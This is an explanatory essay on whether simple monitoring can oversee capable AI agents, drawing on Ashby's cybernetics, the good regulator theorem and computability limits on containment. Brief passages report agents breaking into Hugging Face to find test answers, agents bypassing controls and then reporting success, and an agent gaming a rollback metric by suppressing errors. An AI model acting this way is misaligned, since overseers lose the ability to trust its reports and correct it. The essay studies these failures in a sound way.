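# Can simple monitoring oversee highly capable AI systems?

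## What is simple monitoring, and what would it have to do?

Monitoring an AI system means collecting signals about its state or activity and comparing them with what its operators allow. These signals can range from one number on a dashboard to a log of every command the system issued. Simple monitoring falls towards the less detailed end of that range. It combines a few metrics (numbers that stand for something harder to observe, as a test score stands for capability), occasional audits, and a monitor that watches activity. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have used similar tools for decades. Researchers disagree about whether these tools are enough for highly capable AI, and the disagreement now matters in practice because of what AI systems do.

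Much of the present concern is about AI agents, which *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines as systems that can independently take actions to pursue complex goals with only limited human oversight. Current systems browse the internet, write and run code, work with other agents and speed up AI research, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They can also keep working for a long time. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test set by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. The intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity in its own systems until six days after the intrusion ended.

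### Four kinds of check

A firm that sells payroll software might use an AI agent to maintain its code. The agent would read bug reports, write changes, run tests and release new versions, often at night. It would need write access to the code repository and the pipeline that releases the code. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* lists this kind of access among the arrangements that increase a firm's exposure. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer at NormCyber, told the magazine that an agent sometimes deletes data, changes a configuration or bypasses a control when nobody intended it to, and in some cases then reports that the task went fine.

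The least detailed check is a threshold on one number. The firm might halt the agent whenever engineers roll back more than 5% of its releases in a week. A law can also set a threshold for the underlying model, requiring extra scrutiny if its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) exceeds a set figure. Such rules take little effort to apply and leave little room for dispute, but they miss anything that doesn't change the number. For example, a single altered line that copies salary records to an outside server would not affect the rollback rate.

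A test before release covers more. The firm gives the agent a copy of its systems and two hundred old bugs, then checks how many the agent fixes and whether it changes anything it shouldn't. AI developers do something similar on a larger scale. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes sets of prompts that ask for harmful or misleading output, and red-teaming, in which researchers try to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in a November 2026 research paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use, where a user can change the context gradually. The problem is worse for the payroll agent, because its job is a sequence of steps much longer than any test.

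An audit checks a system or its developer against stated claims or rules, and is done by someone other than the people who run the system. It covers things that a test of the agent alone leaves out. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts the risks into those of the model (dangerous capabilities, the validity of the tests), the system around it (access controls, logging, incident response) and governance (board oversight, the power to delay a release). At the payroll firm, an auditor would check whether the agent's credentials give it more access than its work requires, and whether anyone has ever used the power to stop it.

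An auditor's findings depend on how much access the auditor has, and the extent of that access is disputed. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with continuing access to its models, data or staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

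The most detailed check is an activity monitor, which reviews the agent's actions as it takes them. If the agent issues thousands of commands a night, no person can review them all. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one advanced AI agent now typically reviews another's actions and chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. *Safety Cases* (2024), a study of how developers could justify a claim that their system is safe, distinguishes two designs. Runtime filtering blocks a dangerous action before it executes. Catch-and-contain lets the agent act and shuts it down if the monitor identifies a bad action. The payroll firm would want filtering for a command that deletes a database, but might accept catch-and-contain for a change that is easy to undo.

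### Monitoring, oversight and control

An alarm counts as monitoring even if nobody can act on it. Oversight combines monitoring with judgement and the power to correct or stop the system. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, also distinguish oversight from control, terms that laws and standards often use interchangeably. They use "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent failures, such as a sandbox, a hard-coded limit, or a person who must approve an action before the system proceeds. Oversight works after the event, or at the level of management and policy, to detect failures, repair them and give people a reason to avoid future ones. An anomaly detector on the payroll agent is part of oversight. Revoking the agent's access in response to an alert is control, and the detector prevents nothing unless an engineer takes that step.

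Whether a check counts as oversight or control depends on what we include in the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human inspector at the end. A manager can describe it as a machine under outside oversight or as a single system with a built-in control stage. They argue that the choice matters because it affects how people run the line. They therefore ask firms to state, for each risk, which method they rely on, what conditions it needs and how it can fail.

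Any form of monitoring needs a signal that changes when something goes wrong, a standard to compare it with, time to respond, and someone with the authority to act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that, to intervene, a human overseer must understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have the causal power to take it. They warn that organisations that give people the responsibility without the power create an illusion of human control.

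| Check on the payroll agent | Signal | Standard | When the result arrives | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Share of releases rolled back | 5% in a week | After the bad releases | Automatic halt |
| Test before release | Repairs to 200 old bugs | Known correct repairs | Before the agent starts work | Manager who approves the agent |
| Audit | Records, access rights, interviews | The firm's rules and claims | Weeks or months later | Board or public authority |
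| Activity monitor | Commands and chain of thought | Forbidden actions, or the monitor's own judgement | Seconds | Automatic block or engineer on call |

The standard is often the hardest of these to supply. Manheim and Homewood discuss language models that write code changes for complex systems, a case close to the payroll agent. Developers can test the changes, or even formally prove some of their properties, but they argue that live human oversight is not meaningful here because the system's developers often do not understand what a change will do. A reviewer may have the signal, the time and the authority but no standard to judge the change by. In other cases, the missing element is time. A car's fuel injection works too fast for anyone to step in, so engineers set the limits in advance.

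Manheim and Homewood suggest that firms with no better way to measure their own supervision multiply coverage × detection × remediation. Suppose the monitor reads 90% of the agent's actions and recognises 80% of the harmful ones among them, and staff fix half of those. The firm then fixes only 36% of the harmful actions, even though each figure looks tolerable on its own.

### Detecting, predicting and preventing

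How good monitoring has to be depends on whether it is meant to detect, predict or prevent harm, and people who argue about it often have different purposes in mind. Detecting harm means noticing that it is happening or has happened. Predicting it means establishing beforehand what a system will be able or inclined to do. Preventing it means ensuring that it does not occur.

Late detection is sometimes enough. Banks miss some fraud in real time, but catch it afterwards and reverse the transaction. If the payroll agent spoils the layout of a report, somebody can fix it the next morning, but nobody can make the data private again after the agent publishes everyone's salary. Manheim and Homewood argue that finding a failure is still useful when the harm can't be undone, because it gives managers an incentive to reduce risks, helps the firm avoid repeating the failure and warns other firms. They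 consider late detection insufficient against loss of control of an AI system.

Prediction requires much more. *On monitorability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2024) defines monitorability as a mapping M(A): I → P(U), where A is the AI system, I is the set of input states it may meet, U is the set of advanced capabilities it might show, and P(U) is the set of all subsets of U. The monitor must therefore predict the right combination of capabilities for every input. With only 20 possible capabilities, there are 2²⁰ combinations for each input, a little over a million. AISI's definition is closer to detection. It defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. A system could therefore be highly monitorable by AISI's definition but not by Yampolskiy's.

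Preventing harm usually requires a warning and a control that acts on it fast enough. But a firm can prevent some harms without foreseeing or detecting anything in particular. For example, it can keep an agent out of the salary database by never giving the agent credentials, which works as long as that barrier holds.

### Complexity, opacity and adaptation

In this debate, a system is complex if it has too many possible behaviours for anyone to list. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of fifty steps, for example, has 10⁵⁰ possible paths. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces how the overseer's task has grown. With older systems, people checked a single output, such as a risk score. Generative models produce long texts and code that often have no single correct answer, and agents also take many steps without direct human involvement. Gardhouse and colleagues recount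 an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine. An improved version, installed at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A list of forbidden purchases would probably not have included live fish. The law of requisite variety, a general principle from cybernetics, addresses this difficulty by relating the range of an overseer's responses to the range of disturbances it must handle.

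A system is opaque when the people who must judge it cannot follow how it works. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) distinguishes six sources of opacity, including trade secrecy and the volume of material, where reviewers might understand each component but not be able to take in the whole. The paper divides the six by whether the governed party can adapt to disclosure itself. Publishing information overcomes secrecy, but it helps less when the party changes its conduct once it knows what others will look at.

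The best-known form of this adaptation is Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to lose its value as evidence once people or systems are rewarded for it. The payroll agent could satisfy the 5% rollback rule by releasing only trivial changes, or by suppressing the error messages that would prompt a rollback. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, because if the firm keeps retraining it on its rollback rate, the retraining will preserve whatever behaviour keeps that rate low.

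A trained neural network presents all of these difficulties together. No engineer writes the rules for its behaviour, which comes from an enormous set of numerical weights that a training procedure repeatedly adjusts until the outputs score well. The network accepts almost any input, so nobody can list everything it might do, and the weights aren't labelled with what each contributes. Because training rewards whatever raises the score, the network is partly a product of adaptation to measurement. Yampolskiy says computer science has changed as a result, from engineering systems with predictable capabilities to experimenting on finished models to find out what they can do.

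### The main positions

Yampolskiy argues that it is impossible to monitor advanced AI well enough to predict some of its capabilities before they appear, even if the monitor is itself an AI. His reasons are that components that are safe on their own can interact in unforeseen ways, and that human supervisors are too slow and too limited to follow what happens. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such theorems and arguments, attaches conditions to several of them. For example, it lists uncontrollability with the note "under degenerate conditions". Even without such conditions, Yampolskiy's thesis is about accurate prediction. He accepts that some specific capabilities may be predictable, and he proposes observatories to improve monitoring. A firm that wants to catch most harmful commands in time needs less than the accurate prediction he considers impossible.

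A larger group regards monitoring as inadequate alone but useful in layers, where one check may catch what another misses. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which presents a May 2026 report based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, concludes that existing techniques largely work well for today's systems but depend on properties that are likely to erode, such as reasoning in readable text. In a personal comment, AISI researcher Jordan Taylor called present oversight "Not great, not terrible". By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. *Safety Cases* had already rated monitoring as strong on practicality but weak to moderate on scalability to much more capable systems.

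Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a gap as the difference between AI capability and the capacity to control it. They point out that a widening gap does not by itself prove control inadequate, because safeguards may still have a margin. A gap that stays the same may already be unsafe.

Others trust simple, robust checks. They argue that an elaborate monitor has more parts that can fail, whereas a hard limit can work without any understanding of what it limits. Engineering has many examples, several of which Manheim and Homewood cite: autopilots have fixed limits on altitude, speed and weather, infusion pumps have dose ranges, and industrial robots work inside safety cages. People also watch these machines. The two sides disagree about how far the method extends to a general agent. Manheim and Homewood say hard limits are enough without human oversight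 only if designers formalise every relevant scenario, which they consider impossible when the context changes or the scope of action is unbounded. The payroll agent falls between a fuel pump and that extreme. One rule can block access to the salary database, but nobody knows how to write a rule that prevents every subtle error in a tax calculation.

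## Must an overseer be as complex as the system it oversees?

The claim that an overseer must be as complex as the system it oversees usually rests on the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby (1956) derived in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. In his terms, a regulator responds to disturbances, which are events that would otherwise push chosen variables outside set limits. A thermostat and an on-call engineer are both regulators. Variety is the number of distinguishable states or moves something has or, measured in bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number.

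The law sets a minimum for how varied a regulator's responses must be. The derivation shows when that minimum can be far below the system's complexity.

### A game on a table

Ashby imagines a game between two players, a disturbance, D, and a regulator, R, who both see the same table. D picks a row. R sees the row and picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome, E. R's goal is to make the outcomes vary as little as possible, just as a thermostat should keep a room at the same temperature in any weather.

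The table's only restriction is that no outcome appears twice in the same column. So if R always gives the same response, every disturbance leads to a different outcome, and the outcomes have as much variety as D. The table below has 12 disturbances and 3 responses.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ | R's best choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c | α | a |
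| 2 | b | c | a | γ | a |
| 3 | c | a | b | β | a |
| 4 | d | e | f | α | d |
| 5 | e | f | d | γ | d |
| 6 | f | d | e | β | d |
| 7 | g | h | i | α | g |
| 8 | h | i | g | γ | g |
| 9 | i | g | h | β | g |
| 10 | j | k | l | α | j |
| 11 | k | l | j | γ | j |
| 12 | l | j | k | β | j |

R can get outcome a for the first three disturbances by changing column each time. By then it has used the only a in every column, so disturbance 4 must lead to something else. The same reasoning works for any table of this kind. Since an outcome appears at most once in each column, a regulator with V(R) responses can obtain it for at most V(R) disturbances. The number of different outcomes therefore has a lower bound:

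V(E) ≥ V(D) / V(R)

Ashby summarizes the limit on regulation as "only variety can destroy variety". If a regulator R has 3 responses to 12 disturbances, at least 12 / 3 = 4 outcomes remain. Logarithms turn the division into subtraction, so in bits the bound is V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R), or about 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits. With six responses, R could reduce the outcomes to two, and it would need twelve to reduce them to one.

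He stresses that this bound follows from how one can fill in a table, so no new device can overturn it. A more intelligent overseer with only three responses faces the same bound.

Ashby also proves a version for disturbances that arrive continuously and with unequal frequency. The bound is H(E) ≥ H(D) + H_D(R) − H(R), where H is entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of average uncertainty in bits, and H_D(R) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. H_D(R) is zero if the regulator always responds to the same disturbance in the same way. An overseer who blocks a command on Monday and approves the identical command on Tuesday makes this term positive, which wastes some of the available variety.

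In this version, Ashby concludes that a regulator can remove no more variety than it can carry as a channel from the disturbance to the response. One of his exercises concerns a ship whose bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits a second. Experience shows that these controls are normally enough, so the gusts, traffic and shoals that need different responses normally can't supply more than that. The sea has vastly more states, but the crew can ignore most of the differences between them.

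### When a few responses are enough

Many systems absorb part of the disturbance before the regulator acts. Ashby's example is the tortoise, whose shell reduces all sorts of blows and bites to almost nothing. He contrasts it with a fencer, who wears no armour and must watch and parry each thrust. In the game, a shell corresponds to a table in which the same outcome appears several times in a column. If each outcome can appear up to k times, the bound in bits becomes V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − log₂ k. With k = 2, the minimum number of outcomes for our 12 disturbances and 3 responses falls from four to two.

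In Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn write this buffering term as K and point out that a popular version of the law leaves it out. That version requires a controller to have at least as much variety as the disturbances, which they say is not true in general. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. Withholding the payroll agent's database credentials acts as a buffer, like the shell, since nobody then has to respond to each attempt.

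The required variety also depends on the goal. If any of the outcomes a, d, g and j is acceptable, three responses are enough for all twelve disturbances, but if only a is acceptable, R needs twelve. In general, with m acceptable outcomes and no buffering, R needs at least V(D)/m responses. The payroll firm wants correct salaries and private records, and it probably doesn't mind how the agent names its variables or in what order it fixes bugs. An overseer who also tried to control those details would need far more variety than one who protected only the salaries and records.

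Repetition can make a regulator's task look harder than it is. Ashby considers a water bath in which a draught, sunshine or a cold object may change the temperature. Over 400 such disturbances, there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences. A device with three fixed responses can still handle every sequence, because it handles the disturbances one at a time. Similarly, the agent mentioned earlier has 10⁵⁰ possible paths, or about 166 bits of variety, but a monitor that judges each step separately only has to deal with ten possible actions at a time.

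A monitor that checks one action at a time works only if the harm shows up in a single step. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes two agents in one organisation. One may read confidential documents about a deal, and the other may send messages to a trading desk. Both actions are allowed, but the organisation has a problem if information from the documents ends up in the messages. The monitor cannot establish that without a record of where the information in each message came from.

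Ashby treats the independence of disturbances as something to investigate. When a regulator is too weak for a very large system, he suggests lowering the standard, enlarging the regulator, or finding a constraint, meaning a pattern that makes the real variety smaller than it first appeared. If the payroll agent's dangerous actions nearly always involve one of three external connections, the firm can watch those connections closely and check everything else less often, but only while that pattern holds.

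### What a stop button changes

Overseers of AI can usually switch the system off, a response that Ashby's restricted table excludes. If the firm switches the payroll agent off, the immediate outcome is "agent off" whatever the agent was about to do, so the column for this response would contain the same entry in all twelve rows. In the formula, k would then be 12, log₂ k would cancel V(D), and the bound would no longer require any variety in R. A regulator with a single response could hold the outcome constant by keeping the agent off.

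The firm would also get no work from the agent, and some systems are dangerous to stop partway through a task. An agent that has moved half the salary records to a new database may leave both copies unusable if someone stops it. Stopping a system is a simple way to regulate it only when it is acceptable for the system to be off and it can be shut down safely.

Most firms will therefore want to stop the agent selectively. Suppose nine of the twelve disturbances are harmless if the agent continues and three are harmful. A stop button reduces the regulator's response to one bit, continue or stop, but the regulator still has the difficult task of identifying which group each disturbance belongs to. If it can't distinguish disturbance 3, which is harmful, from disturbance 4, which isn't, it has to stop the agent for both or for neither.

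Ashby's law gives little help with that difficulty, because R sees D's move perfectly in the game. The bound counts how many distinctions R has to act on, but doesn't measure the effort of making them. For example, the answer to "is this code change safe?" is one bit, but finding it may take a week of expert work, or nobody may know how to find it.

R can lose even with enough responses and a clear view. In another of Ashby's tables, there are five disturbances and four responses. R can always get outcome a, can get b unless D makes one particular move, and can never get c. R's variety is the same in all three cases, so the result depends on whether the table contains the right entries. Ashby also lists regulators that fail because they cannot see or act, such as a driver behind a rain-covered windscreen, a railway signalman in fog and a ship with a stuck rudder. Others respond too late,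 after the outcome has started to take shape. Meeting the law's condition is therefore necessary for regulation but doesn't guarantee success.

### Does a good regulator have to be a model?

A later theorem seems to require much more of an overseer. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two correspond part for part. If this applied to AI oversight, a good monitor for a neural network might have to be something like a second copy of it.

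The proof supports a weaker conclusion, that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state of the system. Its response is then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model. In the proof, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome, and the best regulators make the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Suppose a regulator sometimes picks one response and sometimes another in the same state, and these lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall. The best regulators therefore get only one outcome from each state. A regulator could still alternate between responses that produce that outcome, but this adds needless complexity, so the simplest of the best regulators doesn't do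 it.

Such a function can discard almost everything about the system. A device that stops the payroll agent in three states and lets it continue in the other nine would count as a model of a twelve-state system, even though it holds only one bit. The theorem also allows for regulators that perform equally well but are needlessly complicated, and it doesn't cover regulators that are good enough but not optimal.

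John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the theorem's original paper has "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a mathematical paper. He objects that people usually take "making a model" to mean reconstructing the values of a system's variables, which the theorem doesn't require. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, similarly argues that the definition of an internal model is so broad that it covers systems that don't use one, and that the theorem therefore provides no evidence that an agent needs a model.

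Wentworth repairs the result by adding an information bottleneck. His regulator must store its observations in a limited memory before it learns which of many tasks it will face. Since it can't know which details will matter, the smallest memory that serves every task is a summary of what the observations imply about the system's state, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They accept that researchers have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model, but show that an observer can still interpret any agent that regulates successfully as if it had one. The model may then be part of the observer's description rather than part of the agent.

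An overseer with one narrow task, such as keeping an agent out of a database, can rely on a fixed rule. A general overseer that must handle whatever problem comes up next is closer to the regulator with the bottleneck in Wentworth's version. It therefore has more reason to build a real model of the system, though neither result requires a complete copy.

### Small incidents and large ones

Ashby counts all responses alike, although one may take a single person and another a whole organisation acting together. *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity and the Multi-Scale Law of Requisite Variety* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2025) instead measures variety separately at each scale, where scale is roughly the number of parts that act together. In its version of the law, a system needs enough variety at every scale on which its environment requires different responses, and a surplus at one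 scale doesn't make up for a shortage at another.

Suppose eight reviewers can each approve or block an action. If they decide independently, they have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of decisions, or 8 bits of variety, all at the scale of one person. They can handle eight separate small problems but have no coordinated response to a large one. If they always act together, they have one bit at every scale from one person to eight. Adding up the bits over the eight scales gives 8 in both cases. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove a general sum rule of this kind, so with the same people and the same individual choices, an organisation gains variety at large scales only by giving some up at small ones.

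An AI company faces this trade-off when it decides how to organise its reviewers. Separate teams can investigate many unrelated alerts, but they must all act on one decision to withdraw a faulty model from every customer within an hour. If the company has organised them only to investigate alerts, it may have nobody who can coordinate the withdrawal.

### How a small regulator controls a large one

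Ashby concluded from his law that Hitler's own capacity to regulate Germany was only that of one man, although people commonly described his control as total. He left this claim for future testing. The end of his book discusses ways around the limit, and Stafford Beer later applied similar cybernetic ideas to Chile's economy in a project called Cybersyn.

Ashby's remedy is to regulate in stages. A crane driver can lift a heavy load by moving a lever with one hand because the lever controls an engine with its own power supply. Ashby argues that a regulator can be amplified in the same way. His law of requisite variety rules out direct magnification, but a small regulator can choose, build or maintain a larger one that draws its information from elsewhere.

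Suppose someone has to correct the temperature of Ashby's water bath 100 times a day for a year, and each correction is a one-bit choice between warmer and cooler, for a total of 36,500 bits. If building a thermostat that does the job takes 1,000 bits of choices, the builder has amplified those choices about 36 times. Similarly, twenty men who have to keep the temperature and humidity steady in two thousand rooms may fail if they adjust the controls themselves, but may succeed if they become mechanics and maintain air-conditioners. The extra information comes from the rooms, since each air-conditioner measures the temperature of its own room and the mechanics never need to know it. Ashby adds that a doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy could claim to be a regulator at a third level.

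This is the main theoretical reason to think that people could oversee AI systems much more complex than any human supervisor. People would select and maintain the monitors, which would deal with individual actions. AI judges that evaluate other AI systems are amplifiers of this type. The arrangement depends on the mechanics being able to tell a working air conditioner from a broken one, which anyone can do with a thermometer. It is harder to tell whether a monitor works when its job is to judge whether code is safe and the people maintaining it can't judge that independently.

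Ashby's second reason for optimism concerns search. He imagines looking for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he estimates contains about 10⁷³ atoms. If a machine tested a million atoms a second, the number of centuries needed would be too long to print across his page. If the searcher could instead ask which half of the universe contained the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, the search would take just over four minutes at one question a second. An overseer who can ask questions that rule out half the possibilities can therefore search a huge space quickly.

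The method needs a system that can be divided up. Ashby calls a system reducible if its parts are independent enough to be set or examined one at a time. He thinks most things on earth are reducible, and that organised life would be impossible otherwise. A firm can make its own computer systems more reducible, for example by separating the payroll database from the tool that formats reports, so that an investigator can exclude one while examining the other. It can't always separate the parts inside a trained network.

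### Requisite variety in recent writing on AI

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists requisite variety as one of four conditions for being in control. The others are the ability to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and subsystems whose goals are sufficiently aligned with those of the whole. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts the arrangements they rely on.

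A system's intrinsic variety is what it can do, and its effective variety is what it will actually do. A heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard but have a setting that stops it from running at full power. Oversight often has the same weakness. A company might have the technical means to shut down an agent but a culture in which no engineer would dare to use it at night. The law of requisite variety applies to effective variety, so a list of an organisation's formal powers can overstate its control.

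An overseer can also fail because it is too slow or has too much to handle at once. Chin and colleagues describe a security guard who passes an entrance every three minutes, leaving an intruder two and a half minutes to force it unseen. A regulator that can deal with any single disturbance may also fail when a thousand arrive together, as a company might if it received a thousand information requests with the same legal deadline. They argue that AI is increasing this kind of load on existing institutions. It produces fake evidence cheaply, while courts still have to pay to check it, and it has helped people write low-quality scientific papers faster than moderators can deal with them.

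AI can also reduce the variety of the organisation that uses it. Their example is the payments company Klarna, whose AI assistant handled a reported 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Klarna cut back on hiring, but service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and the company started recruiting people again. The assistant could handle many common questions but had less variety than the staff it replaced. The average resolution time would not have shown this, because common questions dominate the average.

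Chin and colleagues use "variety" more loosely than Ashby did. They count heating power, money for political advertising and the length of a fire hose as variety, and they don't calculate the bound for any of their cases. Their framework helps identify where control might fail, but it can't establish that a particular AI system exceeds what its overseers can handle. They also cite the good regulator theorem for the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of its environment, which is more than Conant and Ashby proved. They don't conclude that oversight is hopeless. They say that no one ever has absolute control, and that a shepherd with a dog can control a flock without directing each sheep.

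Janssen applies the law to a narrower question, whether an audit can be the only check on a fleet of AI agents that choose their own paths as they work. He argues that an audit at a single point in time is the wrong class of regulator for this, because the fleet continuously generates new behaviour. He calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof", and in a register of the paper's claims he grades it as a defensible inference that others could contest. His main argument doesn't depend on it. He also applies the good regulator theorem only to supervisors that can affect what happens next, which excludes anyone who only evaluates the past.

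A rough calculation with invented figures supports him. Suppose a fleet takes 1,000 actions a day, and one in a thousand, at random, should be blocked. The entropy of the correct sequence of decisions is about 0.011 bits per action, or roughly 4,200 bits over a year. An annual audit with 1,000 possible verdicts carries about 10 bits. Such an audit could not identify which actions to block, however good the auditors were, and it would come after most of them had been taken.

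More data may not fix this. Janssen's main argument is that a log can establish a legal finding only if it records both what kind of thing each event involved and how the events relate to one another. A log may show that an agent sent a file at 02:14 with permission, but not whether the file contained protected data or whether anyone could have intervened. He predicts diminishing returns for firms that only log more events of this sort. He has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions from a bare log, a log that also traces where information came from, and a record with both features. He has not yet reported results.

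Janssen's objection applies when an audit is the only check. In Ashby's example of the two thousand rooms, the auditor corresponds to one of the mechanics. The auditor can't regulate the fleet directly with ten bits a year, but ten bits can be enough to choose between three monitoring systems, to order a firm to replace one that has stopped working, or to require that "off" is always a safe state. The monitor then supplies the variety that the audit lacks, provided that the auditor can find out whether the monitor works.

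## Are there mathematical limits on what a monitor can detect?

In Ashby's game, the regulator always sees what the disturbance has done, but a real monitor first has to recognise it. Computability theory, the study of which questions a computer program can answer, shows that no program can recognise everything. Several writers have concluded from this that nobody can reliably contain a sufficiently advanced AI. The theorems are sound, but they cover fewer situations than the conclusion does.

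### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find a general method that can always determine, in a finite time, whether a given program will finish on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved in the 1930s that no such method exists.

The proof starts by supposing that a perfect checker, H, can always tell whether a program will finish on a given input. We can then use H to build another program, G, which takes the text of a program as its input. G uses H to predict whether that program would finish if it received its own text. G then loops forever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no. When G receives its own text, H has to predict whether G itself will finish, and G does the opposite of whatever H predicts. H's prediction is therefore wrong, so a perfect checker can't exist.

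If a program eventually finishes, running it for long enough will show that it does. But a program that is still running may be about to stop or may never stop. For example, a few lines of code can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and is still unproven, is false.

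In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to properties of what programs compute, such as whether a password checker accepts exactly one password. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others don't, no general method can decide which ones have it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text or of a limited stretch of its run. For example, a checker can always decide whether a program finishes within 100 steps, as Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider point out in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006).

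### The argument that containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply these ideas to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They divide containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) decides whether a program R would harm people if it received the input D, which stands for the state of the world. Control(R, D) blocks the program if the answer is yes and lets it run otherwise. They then prove that no program can compute Harm in every case:

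1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so running it can't hurt anyone.
2. Build a program called HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then runs a routine that is certain to harm people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T finishes, so it does harm exactly when T halts on I.
4. If Harm worked for every program, it would work for HaltHarm, and its answer would tell us whether T halts.
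5. Since T could be any program, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

A payroll program could be written to search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and publish everyone's salary if it finds one. To know in advance whether the program will ever publish the salaries, we would have to settle the conjecture.

To extend the proof from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could simulate any other program on any input, and that it could perform at least one harmful operation. Predicting whether the machine will do harm then requires being able to predict whether each program it might run will do harm. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

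Their discussion is more cautious than their title. They accept that approximate methods may work, with an error rate that can be as small as one likes but never zero. They note that people run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee of safety. They doubt that this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but say that computability theory can't settle the question.

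### What the replies cost

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge soon objected, in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), that engineers need to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers have proved mathematically that an entire operating system meets its specification, a technique called formal verification.

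This reply is correct. The theorem can never apply to one system and one yes-or-no question, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. Finding out which one may still be very hard, and CSER accepts that complex programs can have consequences that nobody manages to predict in practice.

To make the task easier, CSER suggests designing AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Part of a language model already meets this condition, because producing each word or word fragment takes a limited number of arithmetic operations and always finishes. The payroll agent as a whole doesn't, because it works in an open-ended loop and runs code it has just written. The firm could remove these abilities, but they are the reason it uses an agent. Alfonseca and colleagues expected this difficulty, and argue that formal verification suits restricted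 programs, such as those that schedule trains, but that the same restrictions would rule out machines meant to help with epidemics or climate change.

Another way around the theorem is to have the checker reject any program it can't prove safe. Such a checker can avoid ever approving a harmful program, but it must also reject some harmless ones. Otherwise it would be the perfect Harm function, which can't exist. It must reject infinitely many harmless programs, because a programmer could fix a finite number of mistakes by adding a list of exceptions. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a checker that is supposed to accept only programs that eventually finish. It could accept only those that finish within 100 steps, but it would then wrongly reject one that finishes in 101.

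We can't tell from the theorem how many of the refused programs would be useful. The payroll firm could automatically approve any change that leaves the network code alone, but it would need another way to approve updates to the bank transfers. It could also ask for evidence, as in proof-carrying code, where the developer supplies a mathematical proof that the program obeys a rule and the user's computer checks the proof before running the program. The developer does most of the work. Someone also has to state the rule mathematically, which is feasible for "never writes to this part of memory" but not, so far, for "never harms anyone".

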